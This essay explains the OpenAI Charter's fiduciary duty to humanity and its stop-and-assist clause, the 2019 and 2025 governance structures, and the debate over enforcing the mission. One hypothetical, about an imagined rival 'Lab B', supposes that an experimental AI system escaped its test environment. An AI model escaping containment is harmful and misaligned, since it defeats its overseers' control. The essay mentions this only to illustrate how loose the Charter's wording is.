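# The OpenAI Charter and the Nonprofit Board's Duty to Humanity

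## What the OpenAI Charter promises

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk accepted this when he testified in the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against the company, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. A for-profit arm followed in 2019. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public benefit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by staff of the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, gives the company's valuation in March 2026 as $852 billion.

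The Charter predates OpenAI's business. OpenAI first published it in April 2018, as the software developer Willison (2026) notes. It is a statement of principles about a page long, not the certificate of incorporation that a company files with the state, which lawyers also call a charter. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research and now chief executive of its rival Anthropic, wrote most of it, according to TIME. OpenAI declared in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised, under certain conditions, to stop competing with a project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Both promises have become harder to keep as the company has grown. How much they require of OpenAI depends on the wording, which is firm in some places and very loose in others.

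### The mission and its changing wording

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns economic performance, not consciousness or whether a machine thinks as people do. In principle, someone could check it by going through the jobs people are paid for, but OpenAI did not list the jobs, say how to measure "highly autonomous" or specify who would judge. OpenAI has also used a different definition in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". A system that out-reasoned every expert but needed a person to approve each step might meet that definition without being autonomous enough to meet the Charter's.

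OpenAI chose the verb "ensure" in its mission carefully. The company will try to build AGI itself, but it will "also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to reach the same result. OpenAI could therefore succeed by its own standard even if another developer builds AGI first. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for sometimes describing its mission as building AGI, which leaves out the possibility of fulfilling it by helping others.

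The nonprofit has also had to state its mission every year in its federal tax return. The statement has some legal weight, since the tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, extracted the wording from the returns for 2016 to 2024:

| Return for | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Original text: advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans and capabilities openly |
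| 2018 | The passage on open sharing and a larger community goes |
| 2020 | "As a whole" goes |
| 2021 | The mission becomes to build general-purpose AI, and OpenAI itself will develop and deploy "safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | "Safely" comes in: AI "that safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | A single sentence remains: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement made news in February 2026. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connected it with the 2025 restructuring. Willison's record shows five edits, not six, which make six wordings. "Safely" had been in the tax returns for only two years. The same edit removed two older and more important phrases: the reference to safe AI technology, present in some form since 2016, and the freedom from any need for financial return. The remaining text is nearly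 word for word the mission sentence of the 2018 Charter, which never contained "safely" either. The Charter does have a separate section on safety, though, while the tax return no longer mentions it.

### What a fiduciary duty is, and why "to humanity" is odd

A fiduciary is someone who holds power over another's affairs and must use it for the other's benefit. Trustees owe fiduciary duties to the trust's beneficiaries, guardians to the child, and lawyers to the client. The two main duties are care and loyalty. Care means informing oneself and deciding as diligently as a sensible person would in the same position. Loyalty means putting the beneficiary's interest ahead of one's own, disclosing conflicts of interest, and taking no secret profit. A court can order a disloyal fiduciary to hand back any gains.

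Company directors are fiduciaries too. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so its directors owe their duties to the organization and its charitable purpose. According to Not For Private Gain's summary of OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, the mission and the public.

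OpenAI's statement that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" differs from ordinary fiduciary duties in both who owes the duty and who is owed it. The word "our" places the duty on the organization, whereas corporate law places it on directors and officers. Humanity can't appear in court or ask for accounts. Nobody can consent to a conflict of interest on behalf of eight billion people, as a client can once a lawyer has disclosed one. People's interests also conflict. An AI system that halves the price of legal advice helps people who need lawyers but hurts junior lawyers, and a duty owed equally to both groups gives a board little help in choosing between them. Such a duty may even loosen the board's obligations, because almost any decision benefits some part of humanity.

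The Charter's duty to humanity mattered less in April 2018 than it does now, because OpenAI was then only a nonprofit and its directors already owed much the same duty to its charitable purpose. The word "primary" suggests that the drafters expected others to have claims on OpenAI too. The next sentence supports this reading, since in it OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among staff and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. Promising to minimize conflicts is weaker than promising to avoid them, and it would not be acceptable for a trustee to promise only to minimize self-dealing.

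### The four headings

Under *broadly distributed benefits*, where the fiduciary sentence appears, OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The first commitment applies only once there is AGI to deploy, but the second also covers ordinary AI, so it applied from the day of publication. The word "unduly" leaves the limit on concentrating power open to interpretation.

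The Charter's firmest language is in the section on *Long-term safety*. OpenAI is "committed to doing the research required to make AGI safe" and to spreading that research through the field. Taken literally, this is an enormous commitment, since nobody knows how much research is required. OpenAI attached no budget or share of staff to it. The same section includes the stop-and-assist clause.

Under *technical leadership*, the Charter promises very little. It says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", but this is a claim about strategy, based on the view that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI turns out. The closest it comes to a commitment is saying that OpenAI will "strive to lead" in areas that fit its mission and expertise.

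Under *cooperative orientation*, the Charter says OpenAI will "actively cooperate" with other research and policy institutions and "seek to create" a global community. It also commits OpenAI to providing public goods, which in 2018 included publishing most of its research. But it says OpenAI expects safety and security concerns to reduce publication and make sharing safety and policy research more important. Anyone who argues that OpenAI broke the Charter by publishing less of its research must account for that sentence. OpenAI's tax return for 2018 also dropped the language on open sharing.

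The Charter's sections on safety and technical leadership conflict. OpenAI worries that late-stage development will become a race with no time for adequate precautions, but a lab that insists on staying at the front helps create such a race. The Charter tries to reconcile the two through timing. OpenAI would compete while AGI was distant, to earn a say in how it went, and would give way near the end if a suitable project was ahead. This is coherent, but the compromise depends entirely on the stop-and-assist clause, which applies only if OpenAI has failed to lead. The more OpenAI succeeds at technical leadership, the less likely it is that anyone can hold it to its promise about racing.

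### The stop-and-assist clause

The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI will work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements. Under the Charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

Suppose a rival, Lab B, has a system that already does a third of paid office work better than people do. Lab B's staff put the chance that Lab B will reach AGI within two years at 60%. OpenAI's staff put Lab B's chance at 45% and OpenAI's at 30%.

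Lab B is clearly a "project", as a government program or university consortium would be. It is harder to say whether Lab B is value-aligned, because OpenAI didn't specify whose values count, though it presumably meant those of the mission. If Lab B is an ordinary for-profit company with no nonprofit above it, OpenAI could reasonably decide either way. "Safety-conscious" is a lower bar than "safe", so Lab B might still qualify if it publishes its safety tests but let an experimental system escape from its test environment last year. OpenAI decides whether Lab B meets each condition, since it made the promise and gave nobody else a role in judging it.

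The same goes for how close Lab B is to building AGI. Lab B's estimate meets the Charter's example trigger, but OpenAI's lower estimate does not. OpenAI's staff have an obvious interest in the lower number, and they probably also have poor information, because the best evidence is inside a competitor's unreleased models. The two-year trigger is only an example, so OpenAI could wait for a 90% chance, or act at 30%, without contradicting the text.

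Even if OpenAI decides every one of these points in Lab B's favor, it still needs an agreement with Lab B, which has promised nothing and may not want one. The two would have to settle what stopping means, such as no more large training runs or no more sales of ChatGPT, and what assistance means, whether staff, chips or the models themselves. Antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors not to compete, and the Charter doesn't address this problem.

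Suppose both labs meet the trigger, with OpenAI's staff raising their estimates to 60% for Lab B and 55% for themselves. Both estimates can be right, because both labs might succeed within two years. OpenAI's obligation then depends on what "before we do" means. If it means "before we come close", the order in which the labs passed 50% decides the matter. If Lab B passed it in March and OpenAI in June, OpenAI had to stop competing in March. If OpenAI passed it first, it has no duty to help Lab B, even if Lab B is now much closer to succeeding. If the phrase means "before we build it", OpenAI must stop competing whichever lab came close first, unless it has already finished. If Lab B's charter had the same clause, each lab could then be required to stop and help the other. This could happen because OpenAI's sample trigger is based on a lab's chance of finishing at all. A trigger based on the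 chance of finishing *first* would prevent it, because two labs can't both be more likely than not to finish first.

The tie is no longer far-fetched. Not For Private Gain cites an August 2026 interview in which Altman said he expected that, by the end of the year, OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. An executive who believes that already considers OpenAI close to AGI. If "before we do" means "before we come close", that executive could apply the clause only to a rival that came close even earlier.

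### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI came closest to joining forces with a rival over a weekend in November 2023, just after the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. The rival was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and whose seven founders had all worked at OpenAI.

Accounts differ on who started the merger talks between OpenAI and Anthropic. TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023), an agency story that relied on two people briefed on the matter, reported that the board approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the companies, and that he declined both. Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI chief scientist and director, gave a fuller account under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he did not know whether the director Helen Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had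 contacted her. The proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Toner told the other directors about it on a board call, and a call followed with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very quickly. He said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, but that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive.

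Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner disputed Sutskever's account on social media after the transcript came out. According to AIChief's *OpenAI board eyed Anthropic merger during the blip*, a weak source, Toner did testify that making Amodei chief executive had seemed "an option worth considering". Sutskever confirmed the merger talks again at the Musk trial in May 2026, Reuters reported.

The merger talks aren't evidence that anyone has ever tried to apply the stop-and-assist clause. None of these accounts mentions the clause, although the man on the other end of the call had drafted most of the Charter. When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he opposed the merger, he answered that he "just didn't want to", and he described no discussion of whether Anthropic was close to AGI, which is the one condition the clause sets. The board needed a new leader for an organization that might collapse,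 which is enough to explain the talks. A merger that put Anthropic in charge would also have gone well beyond assistance. The talks do suggest that several directors could contemplate handing OpenAI to a competitor, and the board would need directors like that to apply the clause.

### Whether the promise still stands

*Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause first among the features of OpenAI's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome, ahead of the cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit's control. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

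*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, lists five principles that guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They include neither the fiduciary sentence nor the clause. The closest passage is under resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work".

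Altman's passage is weaker in its wording than the clause, since expecting a period of collaboration is not committing to one. OpenAI also gives nothing up, because it proceeds after the parties have worked together. But the passage could also apply when OpenAI is in the lead, since it requires only an unsolved problem of alignment, safety or society, while the clause applies only when a rival is ahead.

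Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, read the April text as an update of the 2018 Charter and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Later documents fit that reading. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) names the five new principles as the ones that guide its work. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that from a commercial perspective competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. In the Charter, OpenAI had presented competition in the final stage before AGI as the danger.

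However, OpenAI never took the Charter down. It was on the company's website in August 2026 with the clause and the fiduciary sentence intact, and Not For Private Gain found it still posted in September. They add that the 2025 agreements require the PBC to adopt the Charter as the principles by which it carries out the mission, and to publish it. The Charter's text also supports them, since OpenAI wrote that it would guide the company "throughout" the development of AGI and set no expiry date. In the April principles, Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", so dropping the clause by leaving it out of that post would have broken the promise.

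The argument that the promise has lapsed therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's silence, and the better view is that OpenAI has not withdrawn it. But the promise could stay on OpenAI's website without anyone preparing to keep it. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has given "little public indication" of how it now regards the commitment, and asks the company to use the PBC's first annual report to confirm that the commitment still holds and describe any steps taken to put it into practice. Those steps would have to include naming who inside OpenAI judges a rival's values, safety and distance from AGI, a question the Charter has left open since 2018.

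## The legal rules that put the mission above profit

On its own, the Charter is only a statement that OpenAI published. It gained legal weight in March 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit arm and wrote the Charter's principles into contracts that every investor and employee had to sign. The rules that replaced those contracts in October 2025 still put the mission above profit in decisions about safety and security, but other business decisions involve an ordinary balancing of interests.

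### The 2019 structure

A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and OpenAI's founding document dedicates it to the mission rather than "the private gain of any person" (Not For Private Gain, *An Open Letter*). But by 2019, OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. On 11 March, OpenAI (2019) therefore announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that could take investors' money while the nonprofit stayed in charge.

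In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners put in money and mostly stay out of management. OpenAI's nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. The partnership later became a limited liability company (LLC), which the nonprofit ran through a wholly owned manager company. Not For Private Gain (2025) stresses that this control was much stronger than owning most of a company's shares. A majority shareholder can choose the directors, who then run the company, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit board could itself cancel a product or turn down a contract.

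Under the operating agreement, the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Such a clause works because Delaware lets the parties to a partnership or LLC agreement change many of the duties that managers would otherwise owe investors. The agreement also worded the mission a little more strictly than the Charter did, referring to ensuring that *safe* AGI is developed. According to Not For Private Gain, the full agreement was not public as of May 2025, so outsiders knew it from the excerpts OpenAI had quoted.

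OpenAI put its warning to investors in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) repeats the warning that the company might never make a profit, was "under no obligation" to make one, and could spend all its cash flow on research without owing investors anything. In 2019, OpenAI added that it would be willing to merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. That went further than the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, which promises help but doesn't mention a merger. An investor who had signed would have had a weak case against a board that approved such a merger.

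OpenAI also capped what investors and employees could earn. Each investor negotiated a cap, which for the first round was 100 times the money invested. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any profit above that went to the nonprofit. Investors still had a financial reason to press for more profit until they reached their cap. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. It had still not disclosed the details of its current caps in November 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

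The nonprofit was also supposed to govern AGI once OpenAI built it. Microsoft, a major investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI, so the board could in principle have decided never to sell AGI.

### Who could vote under the 2019 rules

The board could protect the mission only if enough directors were free to disappoint investors, so OpenAI committed to a majority of independent directors. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI based independence on financial stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote when the limited partners' interests and the mission might conflict, including on every decision about payouts. The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could have held stakes, and at least five could have voted on a payout.

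This rule was easy to apply, because a person either has a stake in the partnership or doesn't. But it missed most other ways money can influence a director. Someone who owned a tenth of a chip company could have voted on whether OpenAI should buy its chips. A director who ran one of OpenAI's large customers, or had invested in a competitor, could also have voted on decisions that affected those companies. A chief executive with no equity could vote on everything, despite depending on the company for a salary and a position. Reid Hoffman, a director on the first board, was already a borderline case, because OpenAI named his charitable foundation among its investors. A foundation's profit doesn't belong to its founder, so this didn't clearly break the rule, but few people would call Hoffman indifferent to the investment. Directors' dealings with outside companies later became a much larger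 issue in the Musk trial.

### What Delaware law asks of a PBC

The operating agreement ended when the LLC became OpenAI Group PBC on 28 October 2025. A corporation's directors take their duties from state law and the certificate of incorporation, so the default rules for PBCs apply wherever OpenAI's certificate doesn't change them.

The law firm Gibson Dunn explains that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider workers, customers or the public to the extent that this serves stockholders' financial interests. PBC directors must balance three sets of interests, and the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter doesn't rank or weight them. A board could therefore comply with the law while putting the public benefit first one year and stockholders first the next.

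Courts will rarely second-guess the result. A PBC director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", so a merely bad decision passes. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing competing interests, unless it would in a conventional corporation too. OpenAI's 2019 rule, by contrast, barred directors with a stake in the business from voting on such decisions.

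The statute also bars most people from suing over the balancing. Directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, 2% would be worth about $17 billion. If OpenAI lists its shares on a national exchange, stockholders who together own $2 million worth will be able to sue.

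Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on PBC directors' duties in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) describes a private PBC that raised money from two existing investors on terms that would lift their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal. The court applied the lenient statutory test and dismissed the claims. It held that, unlike directors of a conventional corporation, PBC directors who sell control don't have to aim only for the best price. The plaintiffs wanted more for stockholders, so the case doesn't show how a court would treat a claim that a board had neglected its public benefit, though the same test would apply.

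Not For Private Gain argued in May 2025 that the power to choose a PBC's directors would not fix this. If the nonprofit fired directors for favoring profit, their replacements would have the same duty to balance and might feel bound to decide the same way. The paper is right about the duty but probably underrates the freedom it leaves directors. The legal test is so lenient that directors who wanted to favor the mission could almost always do so lawfully, though the default rules would not require them to.

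### What replaced the operating agreement

OpenAI changed some of these defaults in its agreements with two state attorneys general. The more complete public text is the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the nonprofit on 27 October 2025.

Control of the PBC now depends on a special class of shares, Class N. As long as the nonprofit holds them, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them (paragraph 2). The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create new shares that vote on directors (paragraph 7). The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission (paragraph 19). These powers let the nonprofit block major changes, but they don't let its board run the business day to day, as it could before.

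According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's certificate also lets other shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the holdings at the time of the restructuring as 26% for the nonprofit, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for employees, former employees and other investors. If every share carries one vote, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would have required Microsoft's support and about nine-tenths of all the shares the nonprofit didn't hold. Investors could use this power more easily if new share issues reduced the nonprofit's percentage.

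Paragraph 4 requires the PBC to publish the Charter. The operating agreement had ranked the Charter's principles above profit, but paragraph 4 doesn't rank them. Not For Private Gain calls the paragraph an important concession, but adds that the stop-and-assist clause would have to be in the PBC's certificate to legally bind the company, and it isn't. Paragraph 5 confirms the duties of the nonprofit's directors but doesn't apply to the PBC's board.

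Paragraph 8 is the closest thing left to the mission's old priority over profit. On "safety and security issues", the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Within its scope, this is stricter than the 2019 clause, which ranked profit below the mission but didn't exclude it. The rule is in an article of the PBC's certificate that the PBC can't amend without the nonprofit's approval. Its weakness is its scope. The memorandum states that the rule covers whatever the members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role, but it doesn't define safety and security beyond that. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering other decisions where money and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

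The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board that oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. Under paragraphs 9 to 11, it has an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. It can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair can't be a PBC director, but can attend all the PBC board's meetings and receives the same information. A September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board and a contract with the PBC define the extent of the committee's powers. Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to disclose both documents in September 2026. The nonprofit must notify the California attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require it to get permission.

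The PBC must also give the nonprofit the staff, research access and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides (paragraph 13). The PBC must also publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission (paragraph 17). By default, Delaware law requires only a statement to stockholders every two years.

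### The nonprofit's financial stake

The restructuring removed the profit caps and changed what the nonprofit owns. Under the old structure, it had a capped stake, which it received in 2019 in return for assets, and a right to everything above the other investors' caps. News reports in 2023 put its equity at about 2%, according to Not For Private Gain. The nonprofit now owns 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It also has a warrant to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many.

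Whether this was a good trade depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Suppose everyone's caps added up to $2 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion over its life, the nonprofit would have received about $20 billion from its old 2%, and would receive $260 billion from its new 26%. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received a little over $8 trillion under the caps, but would now get $2.6 trillion plus whatever the warrant adds. The nonprofit is much better off if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, and probably much worse off if AGI makes it something larger, which is the case OpenAI had designed the caps for.

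Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that the state hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal before deciding not to object. Outsiders cannot check either valuation without the terms of the caps and the warrant. *Not For Private Gain* also raises the concern that a reward for a tenfold rise gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed, even though its own committee is supposed to slow dangerous releases.

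### One decision under three sets of rules

Suppose OpenAI has a new model that it expects to earn $5 billion in its first year. Its safety researchers believe the model could help a moderately skilled criminal attack a power grid. The product team thinks the tests exaggerate the danger, and the model falls within OpenAI's published risk thresholds. A fix would take six months and cost $2.5 billion in sales.

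Under the 2019 agreement, the nonprofit's board could make this decision itself. Directors with stakes in the partnership would have to sit out the vote, because investors would want the release and delay might better serve the mission. The other directors could consider the $2.5 billion only as a means to the mission. Sales pay for the computing power that keeps OpenAI at the cutting edge, as the Charter calls for, so a board that sincerely believed the money would serve the mission could release the model. The board could also wait, because investors had agreed in advance that they might lose money this way.

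Under ordinary PBC law, the company's own board would decide, and directors who owned stock could vote. The board could treat the lost sales as a legitimate reason to release, but would have to weigh them against the danger to the public and the stated public benefit. An informed and disinterested board could lawfully choose either course. People who depend on the power grid could not sue the directors for getting the balance wrong.

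The dispute is plainly about safety, so OpenAI Group's certificate would require the PBC's directors to disregard stockholders' $2.5 billion. The SSC could order the six-month fix even though the thresholds permit release. Directors could still argue, as in 2019, that the mission itself needs the revenue. Paragraph 8 excludes stockholders' interests, but it doesn't clearly exclude the good that OpenAI might do with the money. This gap matters because the company plans to fund its mission through sales.

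The answer could be different for an earlier decision that looked less like a safety decision. Suppose the tests are inconclusive because OpenAI halved its safety researchers' computing budget a year earlier to serve more paying customers. Directors could consider only the mission if that cut was a safety and security issue, but they could balance the mission against profit if it was a budget decision. The 2019 agreement didn't raise this problem because it put the mission first in budget decisions too.

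### Who sits on the two boards

The 2025 agreements also changed the test for independence. Under paragraph 15, a majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". This test is broader than the 2019 one, so a director who owns a tenth of a chip company might not count as independent. But the PBC's board decides who meets the test, so directors judge themselves and their colleagues. The memorandum doesn't limit how many directors may own shares or repeat the 2019 rule on who may vote when interests conflict. Instead, it requires conflict-of-interest policies, and it requires audit, pay and nominations committees made up only of independent directors (paragraph 16).

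When the restructuring took effect, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC. Paragraph 14 required "at least one current NFP director" besides the SSC's chair, NFP being the memorandum's term for the nonprofit, to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. In July 2026, OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported. They joined both boards. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board alone. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreements' first year, gives the totals for late October 2026:

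| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors of the nonprofit | 8 | 11 |
| Also on the PBC's board | 7 | 9 |
| On the nonprofit's board alone | 1 (Kolter) | 2 (Kolter and Christiano) |

Christiano's appointment satisfies the Delaware Department of Justice's version of the rule, which requires only two directors who don't serve on the PBC's board. California's wording is less clear. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, one of the seven should have left the PBC's board. If it means anyone who is a director when the year is up, Christiano counts. The *Report Card* treats the requirement as barely met.

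OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, since directors who sit on the PBC's board learn about the business first-hand. A single board also did both jobs from 2019 to 2025, but its priorities were the same in both, with the mission first. Now the same nine people must pursue the mission as directors of the nonprofit and, as directors of the PBC, balance it against stockholders' interests except on safety and security issues. They must attend annual training on the difference, given by the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers (paragraph 21).

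The overlap weakens the nonprofit's main power most. If Kolter and Christiano wanted to remove the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission, they would need at least four more votes on a full board of eleven, and all four would have to come from the directors they wanted to remove. They have a better chance to use their independence on the SSC, which Christiano also joined, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. But the California memorandum requires only the SSC's chair to stay off the PBC's board.

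## The main views on whether the duty can be enforced

Lawyers and scholars who have studied OpenAI disagree about who could hold its directors to the mission. Critics of the restructuring say state attorneys general can. OpenAI maintains that its board already does, and several academics doubt that anyone will. Two Harvard researchers worry instead about what a board might do if it took the duty seriously.

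### The case that the duty is law

Not For Private Gain made the fullest case for enforcement in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025. The signers, who included three Nobel laureates and ten former OpenAI employees, wanted the states to block OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI later dropped the plan.

Their argument starts with the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the Charter. An ordinary company can usually pursue any lawful business, and its directors can switch from one line of work to another. OpenAI's certificate limits the nonprofit to its mission and rules out private gain. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* traces the wording on private gain to the original 2015 certificate, so that wording predates all of OpenAI's investors.

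In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a charitable foundation, Delaware's Supreme Court said that people who control a body with a limited charitable purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is *ultra vires*, meaning that the corporation has no power to do it. In a business corporation, approval by informed directors with no personal stake is normally enough to defend a transaction. Not For Private Gain argues that such approval is not enough when a transaction clearly threatens a charity's purpose.

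On this argument, the Charter can matter in court even if nobody can sue OpenAI for breaking it, because it is evidence of what the purpose means. Courts in Delaware and California read a certificate much as they read a contract. Delaware judges go by the plain meaning and turn to outside evidence only if the words are ambiguous, while California judges will consider such evidence if it supports a meaning the words could reasonably bear. "Benefits all of humanity" is probably vague enough for a judge to consider the Charter under either approach. The judge could then treat the stop-and-assist clause as proof that OpenAI thought winning the race might defeat the purpose. Altman's 2018 statement that OpenAI had published the Charter "so the public would hold us accountable to that" would also help.

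The signatories also argued that no price could make up for losing control, because a charity must use its assets for its own purpose, not for good works in general. They asked readers to imagine a nonprofit meant to develop nuclear technology safely that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spent the money on other causes.

But *Oberly* also gives directors some protection, because the court judged them by corporate law rather than the stricter law of trusts. Judges will therefore still defer to most of their decisions. A "palpable and identifiable" threat is also a demanding standard. Giving up control of the company might well meet it, but releasing a model three months too early probably wouldn't.

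The attorneys general also have less leverage since the restructuring, because their authority over a charity covers only what the charity does, and the nonprofit no longer runs the business. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* warned before the restructuring that they might be "commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment". Not For Private Gain was somewhat more hopeful in November 2025, concluding that the states could still step in if the nonprofit kept PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if its Safety and Security Committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

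### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's lawyers gave its side in a letter to California's attorney general on 15 May 2025. They were answering a different coalition, of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, which had asked the state to transfer the nonprofit's assets to independent charities. They did not deny that OpenAI has a duty to its mission, and they presented its commercial history as the way its directors had carried out that duty.

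The cost of computing is central to this account. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Donations could not pay for growth like that. OpenAI raised about $130 million from donors as a nonprofit, whereas in 2025 Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI and Google $75 billion. If OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would decide how AGI turned out. The lawyers quoted the Charter too, citing its statement that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge to be effective.

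OpenAI's lawyers also denied that it had diverted any charitable assets. The coalition had argued that OpenAI held its assets in a charitable trust, which legally required it to use them for charity. The lawyers replied that even if it did, those assets were mainly the nonprofit's stakes in the business. They said the nonprofit had received its capped stake in 2019 in a fair exchange, based on an independent valuation, and still held it. They also argued that the coalition's precedents involved much cruder conduct, such as a nonprofit that allegedly gave property to its own members for nothing and telemarketers who raised money under false pretenses. Employees had received stakes in OpenAI's business, but the lawyers described these as a cost of hiring people the mission needed.

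This is a good answer to the charge that someone took the charity's property. It deals less with control, which Not For Private Gain described as the nonprofit's most valuable possession, but by then OpenAI had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The lawyers' comparison with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, is weaker. Mozilla is also a nonprofit with a company beneath it, but Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, note that the Mozilla Foundation owns its company outright. That company has no outside investors whose interests could conflict with the mission.

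A deeper problem with the argument from competition is that it has no obvious stopping point. Almost any deal that brings in money helps OpenAI stay at the front, so a board that accepted the argument without limits would never find a deal that broke its duty. Not For Private Gain had anticipated this. It argues that the argument works only if humanity is better off when OpenAI gets to AGI before its rivals, and it doubts this because of the company's record. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team and, according to the paper, broke that promise. The paper says the best reason to prefer OpenAI was its legal duty to humanity, which the restructuring would weaken. It adds that if the worry was that a Chinese company might win, OpenAI could help another American lab instead.

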